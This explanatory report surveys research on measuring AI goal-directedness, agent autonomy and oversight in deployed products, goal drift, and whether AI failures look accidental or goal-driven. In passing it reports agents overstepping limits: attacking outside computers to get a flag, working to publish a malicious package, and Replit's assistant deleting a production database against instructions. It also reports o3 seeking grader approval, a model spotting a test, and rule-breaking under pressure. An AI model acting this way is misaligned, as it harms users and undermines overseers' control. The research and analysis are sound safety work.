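When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A score based only on the assigned goal would not reveal this tendency.

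The researchers used probes to examine how the model represented the grid. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. These probes predicted what was in each square, which produced an approximate map. The researchers then worked out the best moves on that map and compared them with the model's actual moves.

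The decoded map was right about roughly 70 percent of squares, and on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 82 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. Many apparent failures may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

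There are two reasons to be cautious about these matches. Some would happen by chance, because often two of the four possible moves lead closer to the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid, where about 87 percent were optimal, slightly better than the decoded map. One would expect the opposite if the map accurately captured what the model was acting on. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred estimate of each position to a single square.

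They also tested whether changing the activations would change the model's behaviour, by replacing some with activations from a grid in which the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in one layer, at the points the probe had used, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. The probe therefore shows that the model holds information about the goal's position, but not that it uses that information to choose its moves.

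Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 42 percent of the time before the model reasoned about the problem and 66 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the next five moves right 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. This is some evidence that the model plans ahead, but the plan is hard to detect after the first few moves.

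### Whether goals exist only in the observer's description

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these methods measures an objective property. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model researchers chose for it, and a different model could give a different score.

The thermostat supports them, because the measures disagree about it.

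| Measure | Verdict on an ordinary thermostat |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: does a goal or a mechanism explain it better? | Borderline |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how well does a goal predict its choices? | Can get the maximum score |
| Everitt and colleagues: how fully does it use its abilities? | Close to 1 |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Not an agent by itself |

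Rajcic and Søgaard also point to cases in which a measure seems to miss a goal. If a mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none, nothing it does can affect whether it gets cheese, so its MEG score is zero however hard it searches. The same may have been true in the cybersecurity exercise in which an AI agent's target shut down after 24 hours. The agent could then no longer get the flag legitimately. If there was no other way to get it, the agent would have scored zero for that goal even while it was attacking strangers' computers to find the flag.

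They find a deeper problem in how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or any food, and it might want it now or for later. Any of these goals would lead to the same run. The mouse might even have learned only to look for something yellow, in which case its goal would depend partly on which things around it are yellow.

The calculation is even harder when agents interact. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of decisions. For the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that communicated during an evaluation, the calculation would be far too large to carry out with such methods.

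Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that anyone who attributes agency to a system must first choose where the system ends and its environment begins, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Something besides behaviour has to rule out describing a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

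This argument is convincing, but it does not make the measurements arbitrary. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, and people who agree on the frame get the same answer. Some descriptions of a system predict its behaviour better than others, especially in new situations. If someone turns the dial to 18 degrees, describing a thermostat as seeking the set temperature correctly predicts the response of a working thermostat but not a broken one. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame.

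Tests that change a system's situation provide stronger evidence of goal-directedness. Psychologists have long used such tests on animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. Researchers move the water, and if the rat soon stops going to the old place, they conclude that it was pursuing water and not just repeating a habit.

Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this kind of test: an agent would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves the way it intends 75 percent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting cheese is:

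0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 percent of the time. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the change will try to go left, which again gives it a 70 percent chance of getting it. A mouse that behaved identically before the change, but only out of a habit of going right, will keep trying to go right, and its chance will fall to 30 percent.

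The test excludes the rock in the pipe, which would not grow if the pipe were wider. It also excludes a thermostat by itself, because a thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because these systems usually stop learning once training ends. Current language models are harder to classify, since a model that no longer learns can still change its behaviour when it is told in a prompt that its actions will have different effects.

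Højmark and colleagues ran a related test on more recent models by changing what versions of OpenAI's o3 believed about their grader. They define reward-seeking as how much such beliefs change a model's behaviour. Two people could agree on the size of this effect and what it predicts even if they disagree about whether o3 "really" wants high scores.

Such tests can fail if a model recognises them. When the researchers simply stated the grader's preferences in a prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one case treated the conflict between the grader and users as a test and did what users would want. The researchers also consider reward-seeking specific to a model and a kind of task, because the same model might attend to graders when writing code and to users in ordinary conversation.

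It is less clear whether looking inside models can answer the objection. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned, but did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal has no recognisable signature. However, their classifiers may have been too weak, and they examined raw weights, whereas the probes in the ICML study used activations and did recover information about the goal's position. That doesn't show that the probes found the goal itself, since a model could represent where a square is without trying to reach it.

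*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes combining the two approaches, using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise goals. The experiments that replaced gpt-oss-20b's activations were a step towards this, but their mostly negative results suggest it will be difficult.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions. Their objection therefore applies mainly to calling a system "highly goal-directed" without specifying the goal, setting and measure. It applies much less to a claim such as "this version of o3 follows its grader more than an earlier version did on these coding tasks".

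Researchers still largely don't know whether a score from one setting predicts behaviour in another. Everitt and colleagues think finding out would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. None of these studies compared its scores with the harm that systems do, so they can't identify the level of goal-directedness at which systems become dangerous, which is what Grace asks about.

Goals are also still hard to describe precisely, though experiments can help. Researchers can tell two goals apart if they think of both and find a situation where the two lead to different actions. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack were in such a situation when they gave up their own tasks to help others.

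More seriously, Højmark and colleagues can't tell from the o3 experiments whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both kinds of model would try to please a grader that had power over them, but the second kind would have no reason to continue once the grader could no longer affect that other goal.

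## Describing a deployed system and not only its model

A model's goal-directedness, even if measured reliably, is only part of what determines harm. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or work for hours with a company's passwords and a payment card. If it pursues a task too hard in the chat window, the user gets a bad suggestion and can ignore it, but with the passwords and the card, the model can carry out the suggestion itself.

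Users may not notice when they move from asking an AI system questions to having it act. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent answers ordinary questions and acts independently on websites through a single interface, so people may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences. To judge the risk, we need to describe the deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions, users and supervision.

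### How long agents work without a person

The most detailed public data on autonomy in use come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from two sources. One was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose sessions the company could follow from start to finish. The other was a sample of 998,481 single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Claude models.

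A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users worked with the tool differently.

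The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic concludes that greater trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed, and that models could work independently for longer than people let them. Working time is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. Even these longest stretches were short compared with the 10 to 34 hours that Claude models worked alone in the cybersecurity exercises that went wrong.

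Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of stretches of work compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes these changes to people no longer checking each action in advance and instead watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

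Newer figures make the older practice of having users approve an agent's actions look like weak supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The company also reports an experiment in which one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

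In a test, people blocked 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89 percent. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team customers. An agent that needs less human approval may therefore be better supervised than before. But the people in the test were not protecting their own work, and Anthropic benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions, so the real difference may be smaller.

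A person who is supposed to approve actions may add little safety, as the crash in Tempe also showed. Interviews suggest even experts take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For example, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

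People are also handing over larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, reaching 25.6 percent according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). More than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which leaves less attention for each agent. The eight hours are a model's estimate of how long a person would need, not a measure of how long the agents ran.

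Both companies studied their own products. Anthropic used Claude to classify the agents' actions because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the records. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of actions by customers' agents. Anthropic considers this an upper bound, since Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Claude also judged 0.8 percent of actions irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, which Anthropic could not distinguish from real use.

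None of these figures measures how hard an agent pursues its goal. An agent may work for a long time because it is persistent, because the task is large or because the user is away.

### Reading autonomy from code

Outsiders can't repeat the companies' studies without the companies' data. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspecting the code that connects a model to its tools. It rates five features of the code at three levels of autonomy. The lowest and highest levels are as follows.

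| Feature | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and to the machine it runs on |
| Interaction between agents | Fixed in advance | No set limit |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

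A few settings reveal much of this. In AutoGen, a free framework for building agents, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input at every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never.

Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen. Five received the highest autonomy rating for each of actions, environment and human involvement. Agreement between the raters was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are harder to spot.

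This method doesn't require running the agent, so it is cheap and can't cause the kind of accident that happened in the 2026 cybersecurity tests. Its main weakness is that the code may show that an agent asks for permission but not whether anyone reads the request. Cihon and colleagues also leave out the agent's goals, which depend on the model and on what users ask for.

### What the AI Agent Index covers

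Outsiders cannot inspect the code of 23 of the 30 products in the latest AI Agent Index, because those products are fully closed. Staufer and colleagues compiled the Index from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and invited the companies to correct it. They recorded 45 facts about each product as it stood at the end of 2025, including who approves its actions, how users can monitor it and whether they can stop it.

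The products differ greatly in autonomy even though nearly all use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy from L1, where the user makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants that take turns with the user were at L1 to L3. Agents that operate a web browser were at L4 to L5, and some gave users little chance to intervene before the task was finished. Business agents were often at L1 or L2 during design but at L3 to L5 once in operation, when an incoming email alone might start them.

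Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although they acted autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

The largest gaps concern safety. The Index has eight safety entries for each product, or 240 in total, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. They found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information about outside testing for 23. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found ample information about what agents could do but little about managing their risks. A company may have tested its agent without publishing the results, but customers and regulators then have no way to know.

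An entry can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. When Staufer and colleagues collected their data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but for most customers it no longer does.

### Whether agents keep to an assigned goal

An agent that works for hours may also stop pursuing the goal it started with, which researchers call goal drift. Drift could cause accidents, because the agent might gradually forget a restriction. It could also make takeover less likely, because an agent that can't keep to a goal is poorly suited to a long plan.

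Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested four models from 2024 as managers of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every stock was good for one goal and bad for the other. News articles and emails then pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

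Drift through actions = (share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure) − (the same share under pressure)

A model that invests 80 percent of its budget in line with its goal without pressure and 60 percent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only goal reduced drift significantly.

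A second test was similar to a feared case in which an AI comes to treat a means, such as money, as an end. The models had to pursue profit as a step towards lower emissions, then switch back once they reached a target. In 240 simulations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. But in the hardest version it failed to sell many of the polluting stocks it already held, and scored 0.72 for drift through inaction. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit.

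Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The models seemed to continue whatever pattern they found in the record of their replies.

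This resembles the momentum effect that Anthropic suspected in Claude Mythos 5. The same tendency could make one agent abandon its assigned goal and another keep pursuing it recklessly, so persistent behaviour is not always evidence of a persistent goal.

Newer models drift less under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But many of them drifted when they took over partway through a run from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. This matters because agents may hand work to one another.

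After 15 steps, Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched. A model can therefore keep pursuing a goal after its instructions have changed, at least when the record of its earlier work remains in its context.

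In a third setting, a simulated emergency room, models were instructed to put insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first. Most models kept to the instructions, and most returned to them after taking over from a model that had drifted. A low drift score here means the model left seriously ill people waiting because they were uninsured. Drift scores measure disobedience to an assignment, so whether drift is harmful depends on the assignment. Menon and colleagues add that models that resist drift could be more dangerous if their goals were bad, since they could pursue deception for longer and might resist correction.

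*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke rules in their instructions when pressured by appeals to a safety-related value such as security. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 57 real coding sessions and reports that even leading models can depart from their usual manner as assistants, though this doesn't necessarily mean their goals have changed.

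A single drift score can also hide what went wrong. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between agents whose goal is no longer in the text they are working from and agents that still have the goal but have lost track of what it refers to. Reminding an agent of its goal might help in the first case but not the second.

The investment and emergency-room tests offered only two goals, with a fairly clear right answer at each step. Real assignments involve compromises, and developers have since released more capable models. The results are therefore better evidence that whether an agent keeps to its goal depends on its instructions and history than they are of how often current agents drift.

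### A profile instead of a score

Harm depends on both the model and its setting, so the profile below has seven entries. Freedom over means, planning horizon and directness of impact correspond to characteristics listed by Chan and colleagues, who call the first underspecification. Strength of pursuit is goal-directedness as Everitt and colleagues define it. Persistence across tasks is whether a goal outlasts the task it was assigned for. Reach is how many people or systems one running copy can affect, and the last entry is how easily people can stop it.

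The ratings are the author's judgement, not measurements. They run from 0 to 3, with higher numbers meaning more potential for harm. The benefits program is modelled on Robodebt. The chatbot and the coding agent run on the same model, but the agent has passwords and works without a person approving each action.

| Entry | Driverless taxi | Benefits-decision program | Chatbot without tools | Long-running coding agent |
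|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of pursuit | 2: finds another route if blocked | 0: applies a fixed rule | 2: tries to meet the request | 2: same model as the chatbot |
| Freedom over means | 1: chooses lanes and speeds | 0: none | 1: chooses only its words | 3: writes and runs programs |
| Planning horizon | 1: one trip | 0: none | 1: one conversation | 2: hours |
| Persistence across tasks | 0: ends with the trip | 0: no goal to keep | 1: possible tendencies from training | 1: same model as the chatbot |
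| Directness of impact | 3: steers and brakes | 3: raises debts | 0: a person must act on the answer | 3: changes files and accounts |
| Reach | 1: people near the car | 3: everyone it assesses | 1: one user | 2: whatever its passwords open |
| Ease of stopping (3 = hardest) | 1: a company or regulator can ground the fleet | 3: officials may defend it for years | 0: the user closes the window | 2: easy only if someone is watching |
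| Total | 9 | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The taxi and the benefits program have the same total but are dangerous in different ways. The taxi can kill someone within seconds and affects only the people around it. The benefits program can't physically injure anyone, but it can wrongly charge hundreds of thousands of people. Better sensors would make the taxi safer, while the benefits program needs a lawful rule and a working system of appeals.

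The coding agent scores nine points more than the chatbot. The whole difference comes from its setting, because the ratings assume that strength of pursuit and persistence depend only on the model. That assumption may make the agent's score too low, since a long run gives it more time to become committed to its goal, and a chatbot rarely meets an obstacle that would show how strongly it pursues one.

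Adding up the ratings also lets a high rating on one entry make up for a low rating on another. Directness and reach may be enough for an accident. A deliberate takeover would probably also require strong pursuit, freedom over means and a long horizon, so a low rating on any of these would matter more than a high total.

A total can also obscure which precautions work. Taking away some of the agent's passwords might lower its reach from 2 to 1, and a shorter time limit might lower its planning horizon from 2 to 1. Either change would bring the total down to 14. But if the agent were going to delete a customer database in its first ten minutes, only taking away the passwords would prevent it.

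Some entries are much easier to check than others. The operator of a coding agent can list the passwords it holds and withdraw any it doesn't need, but checking whether the model keeps a goal across tasks requires controlled experiments like those on o3 and its grader, because records of ordinary use rarely show which goal an action served.

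## Whether AI failures look like pursuit of a goal or like accidents

Observers may be able to tell whether an AI system fails in the same way each time, even when they can't tell which goal it is pursuing. The danger from erratic failures resembles that of industrial accidents, while failures that repeatedly lead to the same unwanted outcome are more like the actions of an opponent.

The two dangers call for different precautions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They treat an AI that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent as an adversary, much like an untrusted insider whose access a company restricts and monitors. They don't treat an AI that causes harm by mistake this way, such as one that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because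 it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and they consider severe harm from such mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the most direct attempt to measure whether AI failures look like pursuit of a goal or like accidents. It follows up co-author Sohl-Dickstein's (2023) suggestion that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Coherence arguments give reason to expect the opposite, that capable systems will become more consistent.

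### Bias, variance and error incoherence

The study gives a model the same question many times and compares its answers with the correct one. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct answer. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Together they make up the total error:

Error = bias² + variance

Error incoherence = variance ÷ error

An error incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time. A value near 1, or 100 percent, means its errors come almost entirely from variation between attempts.

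Suppose two models repeatedly take a test of ten questions with four options each, and both get 30 percent of their answers wrong. The first model always fails the same three questions and picks the same wrong option for each one every time. The second answers each question correctly 70 percent of the time and picks each of the three wrong options 10 percent of the time.

To calculate the error, write 1 for the option a model picks and 0 for the others. A wrong answer is then off by 1 on the correct option and by 1 on the option picked, so its squared error is 2. Both models have an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The first model's answers never vary, so its error is all bias. For the second model:

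Bias² = (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12

Variance = 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48

| Model | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its errors | 30% | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Scatters its errors | 30% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

Averaging several answers helps only the second model. Averaging eight divides its variance by eight, to 0.06, and lowers its error incoherence to a third. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They point out that the method is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because an agent that has deleted a database can't try again.

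### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also trained some very small models of their own. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

| Task | Target for measuring error |
|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU, multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge | The correct option |
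| SWE-bench, a set of real software problems to fix | Code that passes all the automatic tests |
| Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected | The answer labelled as safe |
| Imitating an optimiser | The lowest point of a mathematical function |

The clearest result is that error incoherence was higher on all these tasks when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

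Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. Yet when the researchers raised the models' reasoning settings, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model's errors more incoherent. Unusually long reasoning on a question may instead be a sign that the model is struggling.

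Incoherence did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern. In Meta's Llama 3 models, incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

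The paper also includes Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Because the survey measures the opinions of only eleven people, it is only weak evidence about how AI systems fail.

The experiment with small models was meant to test whether a model first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal reliably. The researchers recorded 20,000 paths taken by an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts something step by step to make a quantity as small as possible. This optimiser moved towards the bottom of a long, narrow mathematical bowl. The researchers trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the optimiser's next step, then let each model take 2,048 steps by itself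 from thousands of starting points.

Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. On average they headed for the right place, but individual paths still ended scattered around it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to keep to it over many steps. If advanced AI developed in the same way, it would be more likely to pursue the right goal unreliably than to pursue a wrong one consistently.

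### Criticisms and replies

RobertM argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that Anthropic's study confuses two meanings of "incoherent". In everyday use, an incoherent agent has no stable aim and undermines itself. In the study, the word means only that a model's errors differ from one attempt to the next. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent by this definition.

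One of the study's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author added that the study had not examined other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also toned down their blog post, which now calls the results "a piece of evidence", rather than "evidence", that future failures may look like industrial accidents.

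RobertM also argues that the paper's abstract selectively emphasises the settings where larger models were more incoherent. He says that in most of the experiments, error incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. An author replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, because incoherence clearly rose with size in both the survey and the optimiser experiment. The results for full-sized language models deserve more weight than either. They are mixed, which supports the paper's more modest claim that making models larger won't reliably remove incoherence.

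Another problem with the optimiser experiment is that its smallest models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming for something else. RobertM points out that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a tendency to pursue something unwanted. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how likely a capable AI is to acquire a bad goal.

Another critic doubts that dividing the attempts at each question fully controls for difficulty. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer. People who think about it briefly may all choose that answer, while people who think longer may reject it and reach different answers. The extra variation would then come from the question, and any solver might show it. This objection weakens the claim that long reasoning makes a model unstable, though it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know when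 to expect erratic errors.

Another objection to error incoherence is that it combines failures that need different remedies. An agent might read a warning and lose track of it during a long task, miss a warning it could have found by asking one question, or understand a warning and go ahead anyway. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the warning just before the decision and giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for information. Only failures that persist after both changes would suggest that the agent's values are at fault.

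Anthropic's experiment with reminders to Claude Mythos 5 resembles the first of these tests. The reminder worked best when the model had just read it, which suggests that losing track of a limit was part of the problem. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents act against their instructions or their users' interests, scores an agent's understanding of its situation separately from its actions. Misbehaviour with full understanding points to a failure of values, while partial understanding may mean that the agent lacked ability or that its written reasoning was not a faithful account.

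### Tests on newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, mainly on models released earlier that year, and more capable ones have since replaced them. No one seems to have directly repeated the study on current models, but several later studies have measured something similar.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, using general assistant work such as web research and simulated customer service. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, a task's consistency score is:

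Consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds four times out of five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, which fits the finding that size alone doesn't make failures consistent. But as assistant tasks became harder, consistency rose for some models and fell for others, so the results do not support a general rule that harder tasks make models less consistent. The score covers successes as well as errors, so it doesn't measure how incoherent the errors are.

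Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, running each version of a problem five times. Adding an irrelevant passage lowered the share of correct answers by about 12 percentage points, and models that reason before answering lost as much as models that don't. But models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models' answers varied from run to run. This supports a link between reasoning and erratic error.

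Akimitsu's results also suggest that systematic error is common. Nearly half of the answers were wrong, yet on average a model changed its answer less than once in five attempts, so many of the wrong answers must have been repeats. Part of this stability comes from the settings Akimitsu used, which keep random variation low.

Other studies look for incoherence within a single attempt, which is closer to the everyday meaning of the word. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the explanations of agents that had failed at a task involving waiting. Contradictions appeared in 0.43 percent of the explanations with the fewest reasoning words, such as "because" and "if", and in 1.89 percent of those with the most. The increase is real but small, and contradictions were rare overall.

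Long simulations provide better examples of breakdown. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly connected to how full the model's working memory is.

Some failures look partly like pursuit of a goal and partly like accidents. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) studies how agents trained to be helpful respond to errors that block their work. They can shift from carrying out the task reliably to a kind of unguided exploration, which may include unsafe actions. The agent is still pursuing its assigned task, but the error makes it hard to predict what it will try next. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, by contrast, Claude Mythos 5 spent more than a thousand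 actions working towards publishing one malicious package.

### What the share of erratic errors can tell us

Error incoherence is an imperfect guide to whether a failure is an accident or the result of pursuing a goal. Robodebt's software had no goal, but its error incoherence was zero because it would have made the same error every time it received the same figures. An agent with a goal can also produce scattered outcomes, since it might break into a different company's computers on each attempt while looking for the same information every time.

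The pattern of a model's failures can provide some evidence of whether it is pursuing a goal. A capable planner with a fixed but unwanted goal would usually choose whatever served that goal best, so we would expect its failures to serve the goal consistently. If a model's failures show no such consistency, it is less likely to be this kind of planner. But the evidence is weak when it comes from multiple-choice tests, where a model has little opportunity to pursue anything except the right answer.

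Error incoherence is also a proportion, so it doesn't measure how much systematic error remains or how harmful that error is. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. A coauthor replied that this would be a much better position, because any unwanted goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. That reply is fair if the small bias means the model has no fixed goal, but less reassuring if the model has a fixed goal that it rarely acts on.

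An invented example shows how much a rare systematic error can matter. An accounting agent makes 10,000 errors of one dollar each. In 9,900 of them, it accidentally adds or removes a dollar with equal probability. In the other 100, it always moves the dollar to the same outside account. The average error is 100 ÷ 10,000 = $0.01 toward that account, so bias² is 0.0001 out of a total of 1, and error incoherence is 99.99 percent. But random errors mostly cancel out, and their typical net effect grows only with the square root of their number.

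| Total errors | Typical net effect of the random errors | Effect of the systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | √9,900 ≈ $99 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | √990,000 ≈ $995 | $10,000 |

The systematic errors make up only 1 percent of the total, but after a million errors they have moved about ten times as much money as the random ones.

Many harms don't cancel out in this way. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian on one trip, braking too early on another doesn't undo the harm. Erratic action can therefore be very destructive by itself, especially if the system has direct access to something valuable. In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business depends on, despite instructions not to. Hägele and colleagues cite this as an example of a failure that seems random. They also imagine an industrial accident in which an AI intends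 to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

The study also can't detect a bad goal that developers have rewarded. It measures errors against a target, and Hägele and colleagues believe the targets in their tasks matched what people wanted. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. The first part and the variance should shrink as models become more capable, which would leave the second part as the main source of error. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking and badly chosen objectives relatively more important.

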